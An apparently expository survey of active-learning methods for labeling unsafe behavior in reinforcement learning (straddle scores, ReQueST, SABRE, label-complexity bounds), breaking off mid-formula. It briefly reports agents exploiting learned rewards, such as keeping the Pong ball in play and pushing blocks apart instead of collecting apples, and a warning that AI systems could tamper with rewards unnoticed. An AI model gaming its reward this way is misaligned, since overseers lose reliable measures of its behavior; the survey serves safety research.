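Safety is often a matter of degree, even when the label is only safe or unsafe. If people rated severity from 0 to 10 and counted anything from 5 up as unsafe, the cost model would need to find where severity crosses 5. This is level-set estimation, which means mapping where an unknown function is above or below a threshold with as few measurements as possible. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every point a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near points already measured and grows farther away.

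Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, introduced the straddle score for this problem. For a state $s$ with predicted value $\mu(s)$, standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ and threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{straddle}(s)=1.96\,\sigma(s)-|\mu(s)-t| .$$

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval around the prediction. The score is positive when this interval includes the threshold, meaning the prediction is too uncertain to place the state on either side, and negative when the whole interval lies on one side.

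| Segment | Predicted severity | Standard deviation | Entropy | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar following distance | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Unusual lane change | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 1.92 |
| Bad merge, of a kind no labeler has seen | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0 | −3.52 |

Entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about whether severity is above or below 5. It is highest for the following distance, whose predicted severity is closest to 5, but that segment would be a poor query. The model already puts its severity between about 4.5 and 5.3, so a label would change the prediction very little. Even if the model has put the segment on the wrong side of 5, the true severity is probably only just above 5. The lane change would be a better query because its severity could be nearly 7, and a label on it would also improve predictions for similar lane changes.

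Bryan and colleagues measured how many evaluations each rule needed to classify points as above or below a threshold with a given accuracy:

| Selection rule | Smooth function, 2 inputs (99% accuracy) | Discontinuous function, 2 inputs (99%) | Smooth function, 4 inputs (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Highest entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Highest variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
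| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Straddle needed between a fifth and an eighth as many evaluations as random selection. Entropy did far worse than random selection on both two-input functions because, after finding a point on the boundary, it kept choosing points nearby and never explored the rest. These tests measured the reduction in evaluations directly, unlike the tests of novelty sampling. But each evaluation returned an exact number from a formula, while a safety label is usually a yes or no from someone who could be wrong.

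Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, study the yes-or-no case, with experiments on human perception in mind. They warn that general disagreement sampling can waste queries on points far from the threshold. They also find, as Bryan and colleagues did, that Straddle queries the edges of the input space too often because uncertainty is high there. In a driving simulator, the edges would be combinations such as top speed with the smallest possible gap, where the answer is obvious to a person. Letham and colleagues instead calculate how each possible answer would change the classification of the whole space, then choose the query with the greatest expected benefit. In their tests, this worked more reliably than calculating the effect on the queried point alone.

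*Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) used the straddle score to choose practice runs that would show under what conditions a robot's skill succeeds. A later variant of the score tracks the narrowest interval found so far for each candidate, so it requires a fixed list of candidates, such as a stored pool. *Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) reports that this variant and the original often perform about equally well.

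These methods have more trouble with sudden changes. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that they assume a continuous function. But severity on the road can jump, since a few centimeters may separate a near miss from a collision. In Bryan and colleagues' tests, straddle still beat random selection on the discontinuous function, but it needed nine times as many evaluations as on the smooth function with two inputs.

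None of this helps with the bad merge. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces 1.96 with a random number that changes at every step, so the rule sometimes explores more widely. The number is above 1.96 about 15% of the time, but it would have to be above 9 to give the bad merge a positive score, and the probability of that is about 3 in $10^{18}$.

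### Calibration and computing costs

A cost model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 10% of the segments it rates 10% likely to be unsafe really are unsafe. Chirra and colleagues note that neural networks are often not calibrated. Entropy sampling can tolerate some errors that keep the queries in the same order, such as when a model turns every 20% into 5% and every 80% into 95%. Overconfidence about one kind of behavior is more serious because it moves that behavior down the list of queries.

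The straddle score also depends on the size of the standard deviations. If a model's standard deviations were all half the correct size, the lane change's score would fall from 1.92 to −0.04 and the following distance's from 0.29 to 0.10. The following distance would become the better query, even though the predicted severities had not changed.

Checking calibration requires labels on randomly chosen behavior, because the queries a selection rule picks are not typical. *Fair active learning* (Elie, Hillairet and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing test data at random for this reason. If a team has 500 labels, each one it uses for this check is one it can't use for training.

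The extra cost of training an ensemble matters less when labels are expensive. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about \$25 of computing, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or \$36 at the US minimum wage. If extra models had doubled the computing bill, they would have had to save about 3,500 labels to cover their cost. With labelers paid \$50 an hour, saving 500 would have been enough.

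### Near-duplicates in a batch

Labelers usually work in batches, since retraining after every answer would keep them waiting. The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the segments with the highest individual scores. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that this treats the batch's value as the sum of those scores. A batch chosen this way can contain many near-duplicates.

BatchBALD fixes this by scoring the batch as a whole. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) describes the calculation, which replaces the entropy of one mean prediction with the joint entropy of all the labels in the batch, then subtracts the average uncertainty within the individual models as before. For example, the unusual lane change splits the four models two against two and has a disagreement score of 0.71 bits. Adding a copy of it raises the joint score to only 0.88 bits, so the second label adds 0.17. Adding instead a segment that splits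 the same models into different pairs raises the joint score to 1.43 bits, so that label adds the full 0.71.

Joint scores are useful for large batches only when the ensemble has many models. On this measure, a batch can reveal only which of the $M$ models is right, which is at most $\log_2 M$ bits of information. For four models the limit is 2 bits, and two well-chosen segments already supply most of it, so an ensemble of four cannot usefully rank the rest of a large batch.

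Other methods take less computation. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* notes that a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. The rule can therefore pick one segment, reduce the uncertainty around it as if the label had arrived, and then pick the next. With neural networks, a common approach is to shortlist uncertain segments and choose a varied set from them. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes DUO, a method that also favors behavior close to that of the current policy.

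### Results on control tasks

Most tests of these rules on control tasks measure reward and use scripts as labelers. These tests can show whether selection speeds up learning, but an average reward may not reveal a rare danger that was never labeled. The clearest evidence on safety is the comparison in which Low and colleagues' uncertainty rule beat random selection at staying within the cost limit.

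Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair they used, and kept the pairs on which the predictions of three reward models varied most. To test this method, they reran training with random pairs, using 700 scripted labels and five runs per task on simulated robots, and 5,500 labels and three runs per task on Atari games. On some tasks, selection by disagreement led to worse performance than random selection. When all the queries came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play indefinitely.

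Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) had more success with uncertainty in *B-Pref*. They compared six selection schemes on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs each and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Selecting queries by disagreement among three reward models or by the entropy of a single model worked best. Spreading queries widely across the available behavior, the usual remedy for near-duplicates, did no better than random selection. Two hybrids that shortlisted queries by uncertainty and then spread them out did worse than uncertainty sampling alone.

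The spreading scheme differs from the novelty sampling that succeeded in Chirra and colleagues' experiments, so its failure does not necessarily contradict their result. Spreading makes the segments in a batch unlike one another but does not check whether labelers have already seen similar ones. The agent in B-Pref also began by exploring widely, so random queries may already have been varied. The benchmark influenced *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), which used disagreement sampling in every experiment because it had reliably produced the best policies among the methods Lee and colleagues discussed.

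*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, found only a modest gain from selection. It chose the most uncertain pairs of segments from a pool ten times the size it needed, but random selection achieved most of the same reward. Segment length mattered more than which segments it chose. However, that comparison held the number of labels fixed, and people take longer to watch longer segments. Christiano and colleagues had found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

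Erskine and colleagues tested entropy selection with a simulated crowd of four trainers, who judged whether an action was right or wrong and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The method estimated each trainer's reliability as the answers came in, which makes even the worst trainer useful. If right and wrong are equally likely beforehand, reversing the answers of a trainer who is right 30% of the time gives about 0.12 bits of information per answer, four times as much as accepting the answers of one who is right 60% of the time.

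After each episode, the method requested feedback on the actions with the highest entropy. The entropy concerned whether an action was the best one available, and the authors rescaled it to peak when every action was equally likely to be best. With four actions, the peak is at 25% instead of 50%. They ran 50 trials of 1,000 episodes on each of six small grid tasks, and measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster:

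| Task | Random queries | Highest-entropy queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pac-Man | 632.0 | 660.8 | 5% |
| Taxi | 209.2 | 209.8 | 0.3% |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 32.9 | 34.8 | 6% |
| Frozen Lake, slightly constrained | 38.3 | 38.6 | 1% |
| Frozen Lake, more constrained | 31.4 | 35.1 | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, most constrained | 19.1 | 26.4 | 38% |

Selection made almost no difference on Taxi or the easiest constrained map, but a large difference where the agent had to pass through particular squares to reach the goal. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes work, high entropy often means only that several actions are equally good. Feedback on those actions teaches the agent little.

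They also tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients. Compared with random queries, entropy selection raised the share of time that blood sugar stayed in the target range from 49.5% to 54.4% for a child, from 69.6% to 75.6% for an adolescent and from 80.4% to 88.6% for an adult, over five runs per patient. Without any feedback, the figures were 36.7%, 45.7% and 60.6%, so random queries already gave most of the improvement. Time in range doesn't distinguish a slightly high reading from a life-threatening low, so the agent could improve on this measure without reducing dangerous lows.

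## Constructing behavior the agent has not yet produced

If a driving agent makes a certain dangerous move once in 100,000 drives, a log of 10,000 drives has a 90% chance of containing no example for any selection rule to find. The agent may make the move more often later, especially if it meets situations that were rare in training.

Another option is to construct the example. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which shows the labeler imagined behavior. The labeler can then judge dangerous behavior without the agent carrying it out.

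### How ReQueST works

ReQueST learns a reward model that covers both the task and safety:

1. The agent acts in the environment without any labels, and the recordings train an environment model. This model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and estimates how likely any trajectory is.
2. An optimizer searches for the imagined trajectory that scores highest on each of four aims: disagreement among several reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and novelty. This produces four queries.
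3. A labeler marks every step of each query as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The reward models train on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2. It ends when the labeler is satisfied with what the models rate best and worst.
5. The finished agent plans with both kinds of model. It simulates possible actions, takes the first step of the plan with the highest predicted reward, then plans again.

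The predicted reward of a step is the average of the rewards for the three labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In one experiment, a good step was worth 1, an unsafe step −10 and a neutral step 0. A step with a 90% predicted probability of being good and a 10% probability of being unsafe had a predicted reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

The search in step 2 maximizes

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

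where $J(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$ on one of the aims (for disagreement, the average KL divergence from the models' mean). The environment model supplies $p(\tau)$, the likelihood of the trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for implausible ones. Here is how the penalty might affect three imagined drives, with invented numbers:

| Imagined drive | $J$ | $\log p$ | Total, $\lambda=0$ | Total, $\lambda=0.01$ | Total, $\lambda=1$ |
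|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | 0.10 | −5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −4.90 |
| Merge into a very small gap | 0.90 | −20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −19.10 |
| Car passes through a truck | 1.40 | −400 | 1.40 | −2.60 | −398.60 |

With no penalty for unrealistic behavior, the labeler sees a car pass through a truck, which doesn't help in judging real driving. A heavy penalty produces an ordinary merge, while an intermediate one produces a merge worth asking the labeler about.

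### The navigation test

ReQueST's most striking result comes from a simple task in which an agent moves around a square with a goal toward one corner and a trap toward the opposite corner. In training, the agent starts in the goal's corner and rarely goes near the trap. In the test, it starts in the trap's corner and has to find a way around the trap.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could request labels only for real runs from the training environment. In one, the agent pursued the highest predicted reward, and in the other it moved randomly. A script supplied the labels. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods' reward models classified no unsafe states correctly, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

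Reddy and colleagues built this test to favor queries outside the training distribution, and they call it a sanity check. They wrote the environment model by hand instead of learning it. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position in the square, with no penalty for implausibility. ReQueST therefore only had to choose positions in the square, which is much easier than constructing a believable run.

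Querying random points on the map also worked, although it took more labels, so much of ReQueST's advantage over real runs came from being able to query the whole map. When the reward models were tested from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did about as well as the other methods or worse.

Car Racing, a top-down video game, is a fairer test because training and testing started the same way. ReQueST still did better than both methods that used real runs. Those runs lacked variety and seldom left the road, so the reward models trained on them had few unsafe examples to learn from.

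### How realistic a query should be

The best value of $\lambda$ varied by domain. For handwritten digits, where the labeled training examples were 5 to 9 and the test examples were 0 to 4, somewhat unrealistic images worked best. The navigation task required queries with no plausibility penalty, as Reddy and colleagues had intended. In Car Racing, queries worked best when every state followed from the one before it according to the environment model.

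In Car Racing, searching for novelty without the penalty led to the white void beyond the edge of the map. Even with a large penalty, nobody could interpret the trajectories, so Reddy and colleagues started each query from a real recorded state and restricted how the imagined states could change.

Unrealistic queries are most useful when the agent will later face unfamiliar situations, provided people can still judge them. A team working on self-driving cars could follow the Car Racing approach by starting from a recorded traffic scene and changing only what the agent's car does next. This would keep the scene recognizable but would not produce kinds of traffic missing from the recordings.

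### What each aim catches

As with recorded drives, a search for disagreement between models will miss a bad merge that they all wrongly score as safe. A search for low predicted reward will move away from that merge, toward behavior the models already score as unsafe. A search for novelty might find it, but might just as easily find behavior that is unusual but harmless.

A search for high predicted reward is most likely to find the bad merge if the merge saves time. The models then rate it as both fast and safe, so it scores higher than a careful merge and the labeler gets to see it. Training would push the agent toward the same mistake, so the search is a good way to find false-safe errors that the agent is likely to exploit. It is less useful for finding dangerous behavior that gains the agent nothing.

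This kind of correction happened in the navigation task. The starting examples showed neutral states near the agent's corner and good states farther up and to the right, at the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these and wrongly predicted even higher reward beyond the goal. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, and the labeler marked them neutral. The methods limited to real runs never corrected the mistake.

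Reddy and colleagues tested the four aims by leaving out one at a time:

| Aim | What it is meant to catch | Typical query in Car Racing | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | Cases where a label would change the models | Car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Worse on digits and navigation |
| High predicted reward | Bad behavior that the models rate as good | Car follows the road around a turn | No harm in navigation |
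| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behavior that is rare in the labels | Car leaves the road as fast as possible | Largest loss in Car Racing, no harm in navigation |
| Novelty | Behavior unlike anything labeled | Car stays still | Worse on digits at first, better later; no harm in navigation |

The digits test used only disagreement and novelty. The low predicted reward criterion mattered most in Car Racing because ordinary driving produced few unsafe examples. Leaving out the high predicted reward criterion did no harm in navigation, but that test measured accuracy over the whole square, which gives little weight to a small area where the agent could exploit a mistake.

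### Querying the states rated most successful

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) also chose queries by high predicted reward, but only from states that a real robot had already reached. The robot learned from a classifier that estimated whether a camera image showed a completed task. At fixed intervals, a person labeled one of the images collected since the last query, the one the classifier had rated most likely to show success.

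They also tried selecting the images with the highest entropy and report, without giving figures, that this didn't work very well. They argue that the classifier needs to avoid rating failures as successes, because a robot in training will find and repeat those failures, but that it doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. Only states rated as successes can be errors of this kind, so those are the ones to check.

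The experiments compared queries with another safeguard, which trains the classifier to treat the robot's own states as failures unless a person has labeled them successes. Each figure is the success rate over ten attempts:

| Task | Queries made | Neither safeguard | Queries only | Automatic failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
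| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

In the version with both safeguards, a label of "failure" changed nothing, because the classifier already treated that state as a failure. The queries helped by supplying new examples of success. The evidence for catching errors therefore comes mainly from comparing the version with only queries to the version with neither safeguard, where the queries helped on two of the three tasks.

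The rule would have to change before it could select behavior for safety labels. Checking the top-rated states is useful when the label is success, because success is rare early in training. Safe states are common, however, and the one with the lowest predicted cost might be a parked car, so a driving team would have to rank behavior by reward and predicted cost together. The team would also have to accept that the agent must do something dangerous before anyone can label it, which is more serious for a car than for a robot pushing a mug.

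### A test with people in a 3D game

A script can correctly label any imagined state, but a person labeling a video first has to make sense of it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors in a first-person game. In one version, the agent had to collect three apples without falling off a platform. In another, it had to collect them without touching two red blocks.

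Contractors explored the game themselves, and their recordings trained the environment model. One contractor then watched 500 clips that this model generated from random actions and sketched a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. A reward model trained on these sketches guided the construction of 200 more clips, half with high predicted reward and half with low. The method did not use disagreement or novelty. The exploration took about 160 person-hours and all the sketching about 10.

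On the platform, ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. With ReQueST, all the falls in training were mistakes by contractors exploring the game. The ReQueST agent was also less capable, collecting two apples on average while the ordinary agent collected all three.

In the other version, the distance between the blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward, so the agent learned to push them apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method tested that learned the task.

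These results compare learning from imagined behavior with learning from real accidents, but they don't show how much the choice of clips helped, because Rahtz and colleagues did not try replacing the 200 optimized clips with 200 more random ones. Random clips were a poor source of rare events. Only about 10 of the 500 showed the agent eating an apple, and a version that used simple labels instead of sketches barely learned to collect even one.

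Performance, measured by the number of apples collected, leveled off at about 250 sketches. A reward model could learn to recognize apples from 250 sketches and still need many more to recognize a rare hazard, so the plateau doesn't show that 250 are enough.

### Letting a person drive in the simulator

The labeler has to wait while each query is optimized. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues measured this delay with a real user in Car Racing (*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, 2026). ReQueST took over three minutes to construct one 50-step clip. The 75 clips behind its best model required about 242 minutes of waiting.

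A person took the optimizer's place, driving inside the learned simulator and deliberately visiting both safe and unsafe states. Ten drives took about five minutes in total and supplied all the clips for labeling. By one measure of variety, these clips scored 25.6, compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's. The resulting agent also earned more reward, although the evidence was weak ($p=0.06$ over ten trials per method). The change saved time but did not make the agent measurably safer, since how often the cars drove on grass did not differ significantly.

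A person can directly demonstrate a known danger, such as a sharp turn at high speed, but is unlikely to demonstrate one that nobody has thought of. The optimizer reached a few kinds of states that the driver missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these were probably rare situations the agent didn't need to prioritize, but an overlooked danger could easily look like that too. They also suggest a sensible compromise of starting with human driving, then running one or a few rounds of optimization to cover what the driver left out.

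### Choosing where a demonstration starts and ends

People can also show where the limits are by doing the task themselves. Suppose an expert driver always takes the shortest safe path across a parking lot. A straight path shows only that the ground along it is safe. If the driver curves around an unsafe area, the point where the path touches that area lies on its boundary.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) chooses the start and end of each path so that the path is likely to touch an uncertain part of the boundary. The method fits a Gaussian process to the boundary points found so far and draws several plausible versions of the boundary from it. On each version, it finds the point where the Gaussian process's uncertainty is highest, then places the start and end so that the shortest path between them should touch that point. It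 uses the new demonstrations to refine the estimated boundary, then repeats these steps.

In a simulated quadcopter task, the method misclassified 0.8% of sampled points as safe or unsafe, compared with 5.8% for random starts and ends. For a simple wheeled vehicle, its error rate on three differently shaped obstacles was 0% to 0.4%, compared with 0.9% to 5.1% for random starts and ends. The gains were mostly near the boundaries. On another obstacle the advantage was smaller, with an error rate of 2.4% compared with 3.1%.

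This approach requires near-optimal demonstrations, but nobody has to demonstrate unsafe behavior. An optimization program produced the demonstrations in the simulations, but a real driver might curve around a puddle to keep the car clean, and the method would treat the puddle as a safety limit. The chosen starting points could also be dangerous. The experiments required most starting and ending points to have only an estimated 55% chance of being safe, and some starting points only 30%, so a team working with real vehicles would need a much stricter threshold.

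### When the environment model lacks the danger

ReQueST can construct only what its environment model can represent. In the digits test, Reddy and colleagues trained the image model on all ten digits, so ReQueST could construct images of 0 to 4 even though the labeled examples included only 5 to 9. If the image model's training data had also lacked 0 to 4, the search would have been unlikely to produce images of them.

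Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this dependence on recorded data. Their method asks people to compare simulated runs, and in their experiments it performed better than asking about stored ones. For comparisons of stored runs, they prove a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the limit has the form

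$$\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where $N_o$ is the number of recorded steps and $N_p$ is the number of comparisons. $C_T$ and $C_R$ are larger when the data provide poor coverage of what the best policy would do. More comparisons shrink only the second term, so they cannot make up for a poor environment model. The guarantee for simulated runs also depends on this coverage.

Suppose merging accounts for 5% of the best policy's steps but only 0.05% of the recorded ones. Merges are then 100 times as frequent under the best policy as in the log, and $C_T$ could be as high as 100. Reducing the first term to its value at $C_T=1$ would take 10,000 times as many recorded steps, so recording more merges would be far more efficient.

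Pace and colleagues also penalize the final policy for relying on uncertain predictions. This discourages the agent from entering situations the log doesn't cover, so a danger missing from the log may do less harm. The penalty offers no protection if all the plausible environment models make the same mistake.

The environment model doesn't always need to include the accident. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the environment model, and collected new sketches. The agent's safety did not change significantly. Contractors had given low scores whenever the agent got close to the edge, and the remaining recordings still showed places near the edge.

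That works only if people can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where opening the gripper turns a safe state into an unsafe one almost instantly. They suggest learning from plastic cups instead. Kazantzidis and colleagues likewise recommend that the recordings include past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier.

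Good average performance doesn't prove that the recordings cover every hazard. Kazantzidis and colleagues cut their environment model's training data from 600 recorded runs to 25, and the agent still drove fairly well, even though the model could barely reproduce turns. But grass borders the road throughout Car Racing, so even 25 runs would probably include that hazard. A hazard that appeared in only one of the 600 runs would have a 96% chance of being absent from a random 25.

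### When people cannot recognize the danger

Imagined video can hide a danger that would be obvious in the real environment. In imagined clips of the 3D game, apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view, and long clips could become a jumble of colors. Contractors were told to score a clip zero when they couldn't tell what was happening. Harmless moments with no apple in view also scored zero, so if a danger was unrecognizable, the reward model would learn that the behavior was neutral. It would be safer to leave such clips out of the reward model's training data and report them as faults in the environment model.

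Other dangers may be hard to recognize even in a perfect video. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems could tamper with their own rewards in ways people don't notice. Constructing more examples of such behavior would not help if labelers kept marking it safe.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels in a version of their method where the person compared two clips and said whether each was safe. When they randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, the agent still rarely drove on grass. When the errors were about pairs that included unsafe driving, the agent partly withstood error rates of up to 10%, but its performance collapsed above 15%.

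## Label savings that can be proved, and where they stop

The experiments so far show how selection rules performed on particular tasks. For some simple problems, mathematicians have proved how many labels a given method needs and the minimum that any method needs. The saving in labels ranges from more than 99% to very little, depending mainly on the shape of the unsafe region.

### A threshold and an isolated interval

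Suppose a drive's safety depends only on how closely the car follows the one ahead, on a scale from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). Drives are spread evenly along the scale. They are safe below some unknown threshold and unsafe above it, and we want to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

Bisection starts by labeling the drive at 0.5. If that drive is safe, the threshold must be higher, so the next label goes to 0.75. Each label halves the remaining range, so after ten labels the range is $2^{-10}\approx 0.00098$.

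With random labels, a cautious team would put the threshold at the highest value marked safe. That estimate is off by more than 0.001 only if no label landed in the 0.001 just below the true threshold. For 95% confidence, the number of labels $n$ must satisfy

$$(1-0.001)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994 .$$

Bisection needs 14 labels for ten times the precision, while random selection needs about 30,000. Dasgupta (2005) explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that the same saving is possible with a stored pool. A team could record 3,000 drives, sort them by following distance and find the switch from safe to unsafe with 12 labels. The agent still has to produce all 3,000 drives, so the saving is only in labels.

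Now suppose the danger is an isolated interval of width 0.001, such as a narrow range of speeds at which a trailer starts to sway. Bisection fails because a safe label at 0.5 doesn't show which side the interval is on. If we divide the scale into 1,000 slots and the danger could be in any of them, each safe label rules out one slot. Finding the danger with 50% probability takes about 500 labels, and with 95% probability about 950. Dasgupta proves that every method needs a number of labels of this order, however much unlabeled behavior is available. Random selection would need about 3,000 labels for 95%, so choosing slots deliberately can save at most about two thirds of them, by never checking the same slot twice.

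Bisection works again once the first unsafe example is found. Each end of the interval is within 0.001 of that example, and seven labels are enough to locate each end to within 1% of the interval's width. Nearly all the labels go to finding the first example. Random selection would need only five labels on average to hit an interval that covers a fifth of the scale. But the driving agent made just 20 bad merges in 10,000 drives, so random selection takes 476 labels on average to find the first, almost the entire budget of 500.

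### What makes bisection possible

Threshold rules are nested, so if a drive at 0.5 is safe, every drive below it is also safe, and one label eliminates half of the possible rules. Small isolated intervals don't overlap, so a safe label in one leaves all the other intervals possible.

Dasgupta turns this into a general measure. To reach the desired accuracy, the labels must eliminate every pair of rules that differ too much. A good query eliminates at least a fraction $\rho$ of those pairs, whatever the answer. This fraction is one half for thresholds, but only about $\varepsilon$ for isolated intervals that each contain a share $\varepsilon$ of behavior. Any method needs on the order of $1/\rho$ labels in the worst case, and $d/\rho$ labels are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination,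 which is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals.

Sometimes the most informative queries come from a rare kind of behavior. Suppose one formula with a few unknown numbers determines how much distance is enough on any road surface. On dry roads nearly every drive passes, so each label rules out few versions of the formula. On ice about half the drives fail, so each label can rule out about half the versions. Dasgupta gives a similar geometric example, in which a small amount of unusual data reduces the number of labels needed to that of bisection. The log has to be large enough to contain the unusual data, and the same formula has to apply to both usual and unusual data.

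A person can also supply the first unsafe example. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) study a learner that can ask a person to find its mistakes as well as to label particular cases. They point out that a web search readily finds hate speech for training a filter, while a random batch of text may contain none. With one example from inside an interval, the number of labels needed to learn that interval to accuracy $\varepsilon$ falls from order $1/\varepsilon$ to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $k$ separate intervals, their method makes at most $k+\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ search requests.

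The proof assumes that the search always finds a mistake if one exists, so an empty result proves that none is left. A person looking for dangerous driving can't guarantee that they will find it whenever it is there.

### The disagreement coefficient

A related measure, the disagreement coefficient, is relatively simple to calculate. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, works it out for several kinds of rule. Start with the true rule $h$ and gather every rule that differs from it on at most a share $r$ of behavior. Call this set $B(h,r)$. Then find the share of behavior on which at least two of the gathered rules give different verdicts, and divide by $r$. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can reach:

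$$\theta_h=\sup_{r>0}\frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h,r))\big)}{r},$$

where DIS stands for the region of disagreement.

For a threshold at $w$, the gathered rules have thresholds between $w-r$ and $w+r$. They disagree on a stretch of length $2r$, so the coefficient is 2. For an interval of width 0.001, once $r$ is slightly above 0.001, the gathered rules include tiny intervals everywhere on the scale. They then disagree over the whole scale, and the coefficient is 1,000. In general, the coefficient for an interval is $1/\text{width}$ or 4, whichever is larger.

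The coefficient predicts how many labels are needed by a simple method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed in 1994. The method goes through unlabeled cases one by one and requests a label only if two rules that fit all the labels so far disagree about the case. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if some rule in the class is perfect, the method needs at most about $\theta\, d\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

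In all these results, $\varepsilon$ limits the average error, so a cost model guaranteed to have at most 1% error could still miss all 20 bad merges. To rule out missing a region of that size, the team would have to know the size in advance and set $\varepsilon$ below 0.002.

### SABRE

An agent in training influences its own data and can cause harm while gathering them, which the examples above leave out. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) extends the method of Cohn and colleagues to this case. Their SABRE algorithm learns which actions are safe without taking any unsafe ones. Each query asks whether one action is safe in one state. The algorithm makes queries only between episodes, and only about states the agent has already visited.

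SABRE starts from a class $\mathcal F$ of possible safety rules. Given the labels $D$, the consistent rules are

$$\mathcal V(D)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ f(s,a)=c\ \text{ for every label } (s,a,c)\in D\},$$

and the region of disagreement for action $a$ is

$$\mathrm{RD}^a(D)=\{s:\ f(s,a)\neq f'(s,a)\ \text{ for some } f,f'\in\mathcal V(D)\}.$$

The algorithm also needs one policy that is known to be safe, such as a cleaning robot standing still. It then works as follows:

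1. It allows only policies whose every action is safe according to all consistent rules, plus the known safe policy.
2. It sets the task's reward aside and trains a policy, from those allowed, to reach states where the safety of some action is in dispute.
3. It runs that policy for a batch of episodes and requests labels for the disputed actions in the states it visited.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, then returns to step 1, where the new labels usually allow more policies.
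5. At the end, it trains on the real reward, still using only allowed policies.

An agent that pursues only the task's reward, and requests a label whenever it reaches a disputed state, might rarely reach one. Bennett and colleagues therefore could not guarantee how quickly this simpler approach would settle the disputes. Rewarding the agent for reaching disputed states removes that problem.

The pseudocode for step 3 compares each visited state with the region of disagreement from before the batch. But the proof of the label bound requires the region to shrink after every answer. Shrinking it after every answer also avoids near-duplicate queries, as RLSF's table updates do.

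The agent loses reward when disputes are unsettled, because it avoids disputed actions. This loss is at most $H\,U(D)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and $U(D)$ is the highest chance that any safe policy reaches a disputed state during an episode.

### SABRE's two bounds

With high probability, SABRE's final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most

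$$A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\delta),$$

and the number of episodes is at most

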